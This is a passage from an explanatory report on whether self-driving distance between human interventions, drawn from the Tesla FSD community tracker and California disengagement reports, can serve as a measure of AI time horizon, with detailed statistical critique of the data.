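# Self-driving distance between human interventions as a measure of AI time horizon

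## What a time horizon is, and how miles between interventions resemble one

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, by convention 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 to track progress in software work. In July 2025 it extended the measure to driving, using the time a Tesla drives itself before its human driver takes over as the horizon. The driving horizon grew much more slowly than the software one. How reliable that finding is depends on choices about data, definitions and arithmetic.

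### The software measure

Most claims about AI progress used to rest on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A rise from 40% to 60% shows that a system has improved, but not what people can now use it for. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a more concrete unit, the time people need for the tasks that a system gets right half the time.

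Cotra (2026) gives an example from METR's results in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks. It succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours, so its 50% time horizon was about five hours. This measures how hard the tasks are by the time the engineer would need. An AI agent that succeeds at a task is typically several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

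To get such a number, METR first times people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses estimates. The suite has more than a hundred tasks, and in its original version they ranged from one second to 16 hours. A specialist needs about eight hours for one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by moving its work to a graphics processor, according to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a blog post about the paper.

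METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

In the formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 METR study that also covers driving, puts the average β on METR's own suite at roughly 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8.

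For a system with a 50% time horizon of five hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives a 65% chance of success on a task of two and a half hours and about 40% on the eight-hour graphics task. It reaches 80% only for tasks of about one hour, so the system's 80% time horizon is about one hour. Because these two horizons differ by a factor of five, a time horizon is ambiguous unless its probability is stated.

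The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon reflects differences between tasks more than luck on any single task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The March 2025 paper found that software horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, with the longest then at about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Horizons were by then doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's (2026) account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that pace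 a horizon grows tenfold in a year.

Estimates of the exact time horizons are less reliable than estimates of how fast they are growing. For Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model in the example above, Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the older suite had so few tasks long enough to test the model. The newer suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

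Even a reliable doubling time can mislead readers who treat every doubling as equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

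### Why driving came into it

METR's original tasks all came from software and research, but AI abilities vary widely between kinds of work. In its July 2025 study, METR examined whether time horizons grow similarly in other fields. It relied almost entirely on existing results, nine sets by its own count, covering areas such as science questions, mathematics contests, programming puzzles and operating a computer through its screen. It estimated a horizon wherever the data allowed.

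METR gives no particular reason for picking driving, but it was the only source in the comparison that was not a benchmark. METR expected benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to come. Trends drawn only from benchmarks could therefore overstate the pace of progress, and METR could not tell by how much. Data from cars on public roads at least avoids that problem. METR found that the Tesla horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months.

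The difference could reflect the gap between benchmarks and real work, or the fact that driving is physical and dangerous. Data from one real-world source are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Supervised cars, driverless cars and the events people count

In supervised driving, the car drives itself, but a person at the wheel must watch the road and take over when necessary. The system in METR's study is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This software steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes along a route in privately owned Teslas, on city streets and highways. The person at the wheel remains responsible for the car throughout.

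Driverless operation is automated driving with no human driver in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities and calls the miles they drive this way "rider-only miles". The cars can request remote assistance from a person outside the car, who usually answers queries from the car's software rather than steering.

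People who keep records of automated driving count several different events:

- A disengagement is the end of automated driving because a human takes over or the system hands back control.
- A critical disengagement is one that the person reporting it judges necessary for safety, for example to avoid a crash or a run red light.
- An intervention is any human correction of the driving system, including small ones that do not end automated driving, such as a press on the accelerator when the car hesitates at a junction.

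The choice of which event to count can affect the result more than anything about the car. Suppose a driver records 20 interventions in ten hours of supervised driving. Five are disengagements, and one of those five is critical. The car then averages half an hour between interventions, two hours between disengagements and ten hours between critical disengagements. All three averages are correct, but the largest is 20 times the smallest. Writers often use "miles between interventions" loosely for any of these measures. METR's figure for Tesla uses disengagements.

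A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its ordinary operation produces no comparable count of interventions. This is part of why METR measured Tesla even though it thought Waymo was probably far ahead. Waymo did not publish the data the method needs.

### An hour on the road as an hour-long task

METR counts an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, and a disengagement before the hour is up as failure. The car's 50% time horizon is the length of drive it finishes without a disengagement half the time.

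Human time is easy to estimate for driving because a self-driving car covers a road at much the same speed as a person would. A software agent may finish in minutes what takes an engineer a day, so METR has to time the engineer separately. For driving, METR assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, so 30 miles of city streets or 60 miles of highway counts as an hour-long task. If the car fails at a constant rate, multiplying the average distance between disengagements by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, gives the distance it has a 50% chance of driving without a disengagement.

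A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder, and driving fits this condition better than many digital tasks do. Longer drives are almost automatically harder, because a two-hour drive succeeds only if both of its hours do. METR suspects that longer software tasks are similarly harder because they may contain more steps that can go wrong. But it found that the length of a video hardly predicts whether a model can answer questions about it, so it dropped video from its main comparison.

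Miles between interventions match a time horizon less well when it comes to what makes a task long. METR wants its software tasks to be coherent units of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. By that rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Much of a long drive is similar. A fresh driver could take over every hour knowing little about the road already covered, whereas an engineer who inherits a half-finished debugging job needs to know what the last one tried. The comparison with mathematics problems is not exact, since ten drivers cannot drive ten stretches of the same journey at once. A car that goes ten hours without a disengagement has therefore shown ten hours of reliability, which is not obviously the ability that a ten-hour software task requires.

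The two measures also differ in who decides that a failure has happened. In METR's software tasks, a program usually checks the finished work. In supervised driving, the human has to decide before anyone can know whether the car would have handled the situation. With the same software, a nervous driver therefore produces a shorter measured horizon than a trusting one. Drivers may also become more trusting or more demanding as the system improves, which would affect the horizon's measured growth rate as well as its level.

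To estimate a growth rate from this analogy, an analyst starts with a record of disengagements. METR used the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. The main official alternative is the set of disengagement reports that companies testing automated cars have filed with the state of California. The analyst then converts miles between disengagements into minutes of human driving, and those minutes into a 50% time horizon for each version of the software. A line through these horizons, plotted against release dates, gives the doubling time, which is the calendar time a steadily growing horizon takes to double. Driverless cars and crash records provide a check that does not depend on the judgement of a person at the wheel. The comparison with digital tasks comes last because it depends on all the earlier choices.

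## Reading the crowd-sourced Tesla data

METR's Tesla data comes from the FSD Community Tracker, whose best-known statistic is miles per critical disengagement. This is the distance that volunteers drove divided by the number of critical disengagements they reported. It rose from about 180 miles for version 12.3 of the software in 2024 to about 1,950 for version 14 in June 2026. Some of the most quoted figures in between are based on very few critical disengagements, and the volunteers are not typical Tesla drivers.

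### How the tracker works

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the first people to test FSD, runs the tracker. According to *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), drivers record problems on the car's touchscreen during a trip and upload them later. A Canadian Tesla owner helped Martinez develop the system. The site recognises its top contributors each week, which makes logging a friendly competition.

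The FSD Community Tracker's definition of a disengagement includes turning the wheel because the car is crossing a lane line, braking because it is slowing too late, and pressing the accelerator because it has braked hard for no reason and the car behind might hit it. A disengagement is non-critical if the car was merely in the wrong lane, merged badly or was discourteous to another driver. Lightly tapping the accelerator or using the scroll wheel or turn signal counts only as an intervention.

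The driver decides whether to label a disengagement critical. For version 12.3.6, the electric-car news site Electrek found 28 miles between disengagements of any kind and 181 between critical ones, a ratio of more than six. A driver who counts a late lane change as a safety problem, where another would call it a nuisance, can greatly change the distance between critical disengagements.

The tracker sorts reports by software version and can show city driving separately to isolate FSD itself. Tesla moved city driving to a neural network earlier in 2024, but its cars used older, hand-written code on highways until the end of September. An all-roads figure from before then mixes the two systems. The dashboard also refreshes every three hours, so a figure from it means little without a date.

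People use the tracker because Tesla does not publish its own figures. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* reports that Tesla began issuing monthly updates in September 2024 but stopped after two months. The updates promised relative gains, such as a fourfold increase in miles between disengagements, without giving the starting or final number. The volunteers have far less data than Tesla. In mid-2024 their sample came to 150,000 miles, about one in every 10,000 of the 1.6 billion miles that Tesla said its customers had driven.

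Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, nevertheless praised a chart of the tracker's data in January 2025, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025). The chart showed 724 highway miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2, up from 85 for version 12.5. Electrek takes his endorsement as a sign that the volunteers' numbers at least roughly match Tesla's own, but this is weak evidence because Musk chose which chart to share.

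### The figures by version

In June 2026 an independent analyst extracted the data behind the tracker's charts. The table gives the figures as they stood then.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | Miles per critical disengagement, city | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
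| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

Version 15, which Tesla began releasing to customers on November 21, 2026, is too new to have a row. Tesla claims that it improves the rate of critical interventions 25 times. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla does not give the starting figure. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports Electrek's estimate that the claim would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. That implies a starting point of about 2,000 miles, close to the tracker's figure for version 14.

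A version's figure keeps changing after release. The figure for build 13.2.9 was about 340 miles in July 2025 and 395 in the June 2026 data. Electrek reported that the highway figure Musk had praised fell from 723 to 624 miles within weeks, as the number of reported miles nearly doubled.

Comparisons between versions are even less stable, because the figure for either version can change. Musk's chart implied that version 13 was 8.5 times better than version 12.5. Electrek used all roads and more data, and put the gain at 2.7 times, from 183 miles to 489. The June 2026 table gives 1.6 times. Part of the difference comes from which builds people include. Musk's baseline included early builds of 12.5 that still ran the old highway code, and Hetzner notes that the improvement looks much more linear without them.

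Some published figures must also be based on different events. Martinez gave Hetzner city figures of 40 miles for version 13.2 and 21 for version 12.5, but the later table has 217 and 129. The later figures are five to six times higher, which is about the same as the ratio between the figures for critical disengagements and all disengagements for version 12.3.6. The lower pair probably includes every disengagement, although Hetzner describes it as critical ones only. Comparing the lower figure for version 12.5 with the later table's figure for version 13.2 would show a tenfold improvement, although the distance less than doubles within either source.

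### The version 14.1 spike

Tesla began rolling out version 14 to some customers in October 2025, Electrek reported. The tracker soon showed 9,263 miles per critical disengagement for version 14.1, about 20 times the figure for 13.2. Tesla then released version 14.2 to its whole North American fleet of newer cars, about 1.5 million, with a 30-day free trial, and the figure for that version was 1,642 miles. At least one stock analyst read the drop as a collapse in safety.

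How seriously to take either number depends on how many events lie behind it. The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. Suppose volunteers drive M miles and record k critical disengagements. The best estimate is M/k miles per event, and the 95% interval around it runs

from M / U to M / L, where L = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k) and U = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2).

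Here χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability p. L and U are the smallest and largest expected counts reasonably compatible with having seen k events. For a single event, L is 0.0253 and U is 5.57, so one event in 9,263 miles is compatible with anything from about 1,660 to 366,000 miles per event.

The interval narrows quickly at first and then slowly:

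| Critical disengagements recorded | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 to 39.5 |
| 3 | 0.34 to 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.54 to 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.70 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.2 |

The 342-mile figure for build 13.2.9 comes from 40,000 miles of driving, which implies about 117 critical disengagements and an interval of about 285 to 413 miles. The later figure of 395 lies inside that interval, so chance alone could explain the drift. The uncertainty grows as the software improves, because failures become rarer while volunteers drive no more than before. If version 15 really goes 50,000 miles between critical interventions, volunteers would have to log half a million miles to record ten, and the interval would still run from about 27,000 to 104,000 miles.

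The analyst who extracted the June 2026 data did plot intervals, but they cannot be correct measures of random variation. The analyst describes the interval for version 14.1 as extremely wide, but the accompanying code draws it from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, less than 1.4% either side of the midpoint. A Poisson interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of driving, while the tracker has only hundreds of thousands of miles in total. The interval for version 13.2 is too wide. It runs from 218 to 670 miles, but the roughly 90,000 miles that volunteers had logged by mid-2025 would give about 390 to 510.

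### Three explanations for the fall

The same analyst tested whether the fall was due to an influx of inexperienced testers, worse software, or a first figure based on too little driving, and concluded that it was the last. That is probably right, but the tests support it less firmly than the analyst suggests.

To test for dilution, the analyst used the tracker's option to exclude testers with fewer than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point on any version, and the analyst concluded that filtering made no difference. The figure for version 14.2 did not change at all, so people who tried the software for a day or two do not explain why it is lower. But a free-trial user passes 50 miles within a few days of commuting, so newcomers who kept driving could still have diluted the data.

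The minimum-mileage filter makes a large difference for version 14.1. The share of drives without a critical disengagement is 99.8% with the filter and 99.4% without it, so removing the filter triples the share of drives that have one, from 0.2% to 0.6%. At about 18 miles a drive, that is one critical disengagement per 9,000 miles with the filter and one per 3,000 without it. Most of the spike therefore disappears when the lowest-mileage testers are included. The analyst notes that a few newcomers stopped driving with the system after one critical disengagement. The filter excludes these people because they drove so few miles.

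Between 14.1 and 14.2, the share of drives without a critical disengagement fell from 99.8% to 98.9%, so drives with at least one became more than five times as common. This is the same decline as the fall in miles, measured per drive. It undercuts another of the analyst's arguments, that the software cannot have got much worse because the share "barely moved".

For the second test, the analyst used the 17 testers, out of 387 in the records, who had usable data on both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. Comparing each tester with themselves removes differences between drivers, but the result could still be chance, since 17 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about 7% of the time. The data also left out anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions,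 which excludes the drivers for whom the software worked best. Above all, the test compares version 13 with version 14, but the fall to be explained happened between 14.1 and 14.2.

In a plot of each build by release date, the extreme values belong to the builds with the fewest drives, which is the pattern chance would produce when data are thin. Whether chance could produce the whole fall depends on the number of events. If the 9,263 miles contained one critical disengagement, the interval for miles per event begins at about 1,660, just above the 1,642 of version 14.2, so chance alone is barely enough. With three events at the same rate, the interval would begin near 3,200 miles, and something else would have to differ, such as the drivers or their roads. Including the low-mileage testers removes this difficulty, because three events in 9,000 miles are compatible with anything from about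 1,000 to 14,500 miles per event. Thin data and a filter that dropped the unluckiest testers are together enough to explain the spike, so the record can be explained without a decline in the software.

The analyst puts the true figure for version 14 at 1,500 to 2,000 miles and calls this a five- to eightfold improvement on version 13. But that range is about 3.5 to 4.5 times the 444 miles that the table gives for version 13.2.

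One build, 14.3.2, does seem to have been worse. In version 14.3 the share of drives with no disengagement of any kind fell from 83.1% to 64.5%, so drives with a disengagement became about twice as common. The analyst traces the drop to 14.3.2, in which owners reported navigation errors and braking for no reason, and finds some recovery in 14.3.3. Miles per critical disengagement rose slightly in version 14.3, so someone who counted only critical disengagements would conclude that it was a small improvement.

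### When nobody records a failure

Of the tester records for version 14, 76% contain no critical disengagement, so dividing miles by disengagements can't give an average distance for them. These records can still give a lower limit. After M miles without a critical disengagement, one can say with 95% confidence that the average distance between them is at least M/3 miles. If the true average were M/3, M miles would contain three disengagements on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−3, or about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

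The division by three is easy to overlook, as the June 2026 analysis shows. Volunteers in Nevada had logged 21,363 miles without a critical disengagement, and the analyst treated that distance as a lower limit on the state's average distance between critical disengagements. Dividing by three gives a lower limit of about 7,100 miles.

The rule also fails for streaks that people pick out afterwards, because it assumes that the driver or distance was chosen before anyone knew the result. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports on a salesman from Washington state whose Model 3 drove that far without his intervention. Applied naively, the rule would put the average distance between critical disengagements at no less than 6,700 miles. But the story exists because the streak was unusual. If critical disengagements came every 2,000 miles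 on average, a given driver would have about one chance in 22,000 of covering 20,000 miles without one. Among a million drivers who each went that far, about 45 would do so by luck.

### Who drives, and where

The Poisson interval accounts only for uncertainty from chance. It understates even that, because it assumes that events are independent, while one cautious driver may report dozens of critical disengagements on the same commute. The remaining errors come from who volunteers and how they drive, and more miles from the same people would not remove them.

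Volunteers are mostly experienced enthusiasts. They know where the system struggles and may avoid those places or switch it off beforehand, which inflates the distance between interventions. Disengagements that drivers forget to log also inflate it. Enthusiasm matters most just after a release, because a new version's first figures come from unusually skilled and well-disposed drivers. Tesla gave version 14.3 first to a small group of experienced testers and influencers, according to TeslaOracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)*, and eight days after the release of 14.3.1 only about 1% of the North American fleet had it. The measured distance is therefore likely to jump at launch and then fall, even if the software stays the same.

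The choice of roads has a large effect, but it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the overall figure. The June 2026 breakdown gives 80 miles per critical disengagement in Oregon, 345 in California and 2,524 in Texas. Some of that spread is due to chance and some to individual drivers, but a surge of reports from Texas would raise the overall figure even if the software didn't change.

The balance between city and highway driving has a similar effect. If a car goes 700 miles between critical disengagements in the city and 2,000 on the highway, its combined figure is about 1,120 miles when 42% of its miles are in the city and about 930 when 62% are. The analyst puts city driving at about 62% of the tracker's miles. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) gives a non-highway share of 42% for all FSD driving, up from 36% a year earlier, based on Tesla's October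 2026 report. On those numbers, volunteers drive harder roads than other owners, and the tracker's figure is too low.

The 62% city share of miles does not fit the version table, though. City disengagements cannot outnumber all disengagements, so the city share cannot exceed the city miles per disengagement divided by the all-roads miles per disengagement. For version 14.2 that is 696 divided by 1,642, or 42%. Either the share is wrong or the two columns cover different sets of drives. Until someone resolves this, the city column is safer for comparing versions, because a change in the mix of roads affects it less.

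Drivers who take over early make the recorded distance between critical disengagements too short, because some of these disengagements are unnecessary. If half were unnecessary, the true average distance would be double the recorded one. This error does not affect the growth rate as long as the unnecessary share stays constant.

Drivers' growing trust in the software does raise the growth rate of the recorded distance between interventions. Drivers who have seen the car handle a junction a hundred times will wait longer before they step in at the next one. TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6)* describes another reason to wait: since May 2026, the screen has displayed the distance driven since the last intervention and the driver's longest streak. Suppose the software's true reliability doubles every two years, while drivers become 20% less likely each year to take over in the same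 situation. The recorded distance would then double in about 15 months. It would grow more slowly if drivers' standards rose and they began to label as critical the mistakes they once dismissed. For critical disengagements, growing trust seems likely to have the larger effect, because changing tastes have less influence on what drivers consider a safety problem than on what they consider a nuisance.

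The last complication is that the versions ran on different hardware. Version 13 ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, known as HW4, while version 12.5 also ran on the older HW3. The gain from 12.5 to 13 therefore reflects both better software and the removal of the weaker cars, so it overstates what the software alone achieved. HW3 owners now have a reduced version called 14.1 Lite. In August 2026 one of them said it had driven over a log at 32 miles an hour without stopping (Lambert, 2026, *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*). If reports from those cars enter the tracker under version 14, they will probably lower that version's figure and make progress look slower than it was for owners of newer cars.

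## Reading California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements. The reports cover far more miles than the volunteers' Tesla tracker, but they do not give a more reliable growth rate. The distance Waymo's test cars drove between reported disengagements doubled about every 17 months from 2018 to 2020, but its growth from 2018 to 2025 implies a doubling time of nearly nine years. Much of the difference probably comes from changes in which cars and roads the reports cover.

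### What the rules required

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which lets a company offer its cars or rides commercially. Under the old rules, companies with either testing permit filed a report every January 1 for the 12 months to the end of November, according to the trade publication CollisionWeek. The 2020 figures therefore run from December 2019 to November 2020. Each report listed the monthly mileage of every car and, for each disengagement, the date, the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and a short description of the cause.

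The reports left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), they exclude driving on private roads, in other states, and in simulation, as well as any system below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 a human must watch the road throughout, while from Level 3 the system does all the driving when engaged. Tesla's FSD is exempt because it is a Level 2 system, as Crowe (2021) points out in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, so California's reports offer no official check on the Tesla tracker. Cars in service under a deployment permit were also exempt, which mattered more as Waymo's service grew.

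A disengagement counted if the technology failed or the safety driver needed to take immediate control, but companies decided for themselves when a driver had needed to. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that each company used its own definition. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and left out cases where nothing bad would have happened. Its report for 2016, quoted in Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*, put its disengagements of all kinds at "many thousands" a year, most of them routine, while the number it reported for 2017 was 63.

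Waymo's reported disengagements are therefore closer to the Tesla tracker's critical disengagements than to its full count, but Waymo uses a simulator to decide which ones count, whereas the tracker relies on drivers' judgement. Using a simulator can affect the trend in miles per disengagement as well as the level. Suppose safety drivers take over 2,000 times in a year and the company's simulations show that 95% of the takeovers were unnecessary, leaving 100 to report. If mileage and takeovers stay the same the next year but a revised simulator raises that share to 97.5%, the company reports 50. Its miles per disengagement double although the car drives no better.

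Other companies counted much more broadly. In 2017 Mercedes-Benz reported 824 disengagements in about 1,088 miles, or one every 1.3 miles, according to Claims Journal (2018). Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of the 2014 to 2018 reports in which two companies accounted for about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements. Apple alone reported 73% of the 2022 total. A statewide average would therefore mostly reflect whichever company counted most broadly. The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Following one company over time avoids most of this problem, as long as its definition of a disengagement, its cars and its roads stay much the same.

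### Waymo's yearly figures

| Year to November | Test miles with a safety driver | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.26 million | 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2022 | – | – | about 17,000 |
| 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 17,311 |
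| 2024 | – | – | below 19,234 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 |

The Robot Report, a robotics news site, gives the average miles per disengagement for 2016, and Waymo (2019) gives the averages for 2017 and 2018. The 2019 average comes from a reposted Verge story. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) counted 224 disengagements over 2.71 million miles in the DMV's combined files for 2018 and 2019. That total fits both years' averages only if 114 disengagements occurred in 2018 and 110 in 2019. Crowe gives the 2020 average, and Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* gives the 2023 average.

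The figures for 2022 and 2024 are the weakest. The 2022 figure is rounded and unofficial. The 2024 figure is only an upper limit, because the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...* gives exact numbers for 2025 but states only that Waymo did worse the year before.

Press accounts of Waymo's 2021 disengagements disagree. Another reposted Verge story gives 292 disengagements, a rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles, and one disengagement every 7,200 miles. The last two numbers conflict, since a rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles means one disengagement about every 7,900 miles. The research firm IDTechEx puts Waymo's mileage that year at 2.3 million, and dividing that by 292 also gives about 7,900.

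The doubling time between two years is the number of months elapsed times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two figures. From 2018 to 2020 Waymo's figure grew 2.72 times, so the doubling time was 24 × 0.693 / 1.00, or about 17 months. From 2018 to 2025 it grew 1.75 times, so the doubling time was 84 × 0.693 / 0.557, or about 105 months. Starting from the low point in 2021 gives a doubling time of about three years, and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all nine known figures gives about five years. If the pace of 2018 to 2020 had continued, Waymo would have reached about 365,000 miles per disengagement in 2025, 19 times the actual figure.

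The 2020 peak is based on 21 disengagements, so its Poisson interval is wide, from about 19,600 to 48,400 miles. That uncertainty alone is consistent with a doubling time since 2018 of anywhere from 11 to 29 months. The 2020 interval also overlaps the one for 2025, about 16,600 to 22,400 miles, so the cars may have been at least as reliable in 2025 as in 2020. But chance cannot explain the fall in 2021, when 292 disengagements give an interval of only about 7,100 to 8,900 miles.

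### Why the figures stalled

Waymo blamed the 2021 drop on the introduction of a new vehicle. IDTechEx suspected it came from Waymo's greatly increased testing in San Francisco, among dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Both explanations are plausible, but the reports cannot be used to separate them because, as Hong and colleagues note, the data do not include the vehicle model or whether a street was busy. The written descriptions add little because companies reuse the same phrases. Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the descriptions for 2022 and 2023 were distinct. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers who tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios often could not reconstruct what had happened.

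The slow growth after 2021 probably has more to do with Waymo's success. Once its cars could handle an area without a safety driver, Waymo could run a paid service there under its deployment permit, and the reports no longer included those miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cites Waymo figures of 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles in 2024. All companies together reported 4.5 million test miles in California that year, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

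Test mileage had been about 9.1 million in 2023. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), attributes the fall mainly to Waymo's move from testing to deployment. But the loss of Cruise's driverless test miles accounts for more than 40% of the fall. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had driven over 2 million of these miles in 2023 before California revoked its driverless permits that October.

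Progress looks slower than it is when the reports no longer include the easiest driving. Suppose a company's cars go 40,000 miles between disengagements on easy streets and 8,000 on hard ones, and it splits its test miles equally between the two. Its reported figure is about 13,300 miles. Over the next year the software becomes twice as reliable on both, but the company opens a driverless service on the easy streets and tests only on the hard ones. It now reports 16,000 miles per disengagement, an increase of a fifth, which implies a doubling time of nearly four years instead of one.

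The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) would have required companies to report disengagements by cars in service as well as cars being tested, starting in July 2025, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Waymo's driverless crash record is therefore better evidence about its mature service than these reports are.

### Zoox, Nuro and Cruise

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had one of the steepest rises in the reports. In 2017 it reported 14 disengagements in 2,244 miles, or one every 160 miles. It reached 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020 and 177,602 in 2023, according to The Robot Report. That is a 109-fold increase in three years, or a doubling about every five months. In 2025 it was 60,682 miles per disengagement, about a third of the 2023 level.

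The last two figures are each based on few disengagements. There were 20 in 2025, which gives an interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. In 2023 there were probably no more than eight. Waymo drove about 65% of that year's safety-driver miles and Cruise drove another 580,000, which left roughly 1.4 million for everyone else. Even if Zoox drove all of those, 177,602 miles per disengagement would mean only eight disengagements, and the interval would start at about 90,000 miles. Much of the apparent decline could therefore be due to chance.

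Nuro's fall is too large to explain that way. Its average dropped from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024, with 103 disengagements, to 646 in 2025, with 244. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Nuro's partner Uber, presented this as evidence that the technology wasn't ready. But Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid at the time, which may explain the drop. Waymo had also cited a new vehicle to explain its 2021 figure. A new vehicle doesn't as easily explain why Nuro made almost no measured progress in the five years before the fall, going from 2,022 miles in 2019 to 2,044 in 2024.

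A company can report few disengagements and still have a serious safety failure, as Cruise did. It reported nine disengagements in 2022 and none in 2023, over about 580,000 miles with safety drivers. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A disengagement count for cars with safety drivers could not have included that failure, because the car had no driver to take over.

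### A statistical model of the reports

Yearly averages throw away the date of each disengagement, which the DMV has published since December 2017. Hong and colleagues used these dates to model two years of testing by Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI. In their model, each car has disengagements at the rate

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t).

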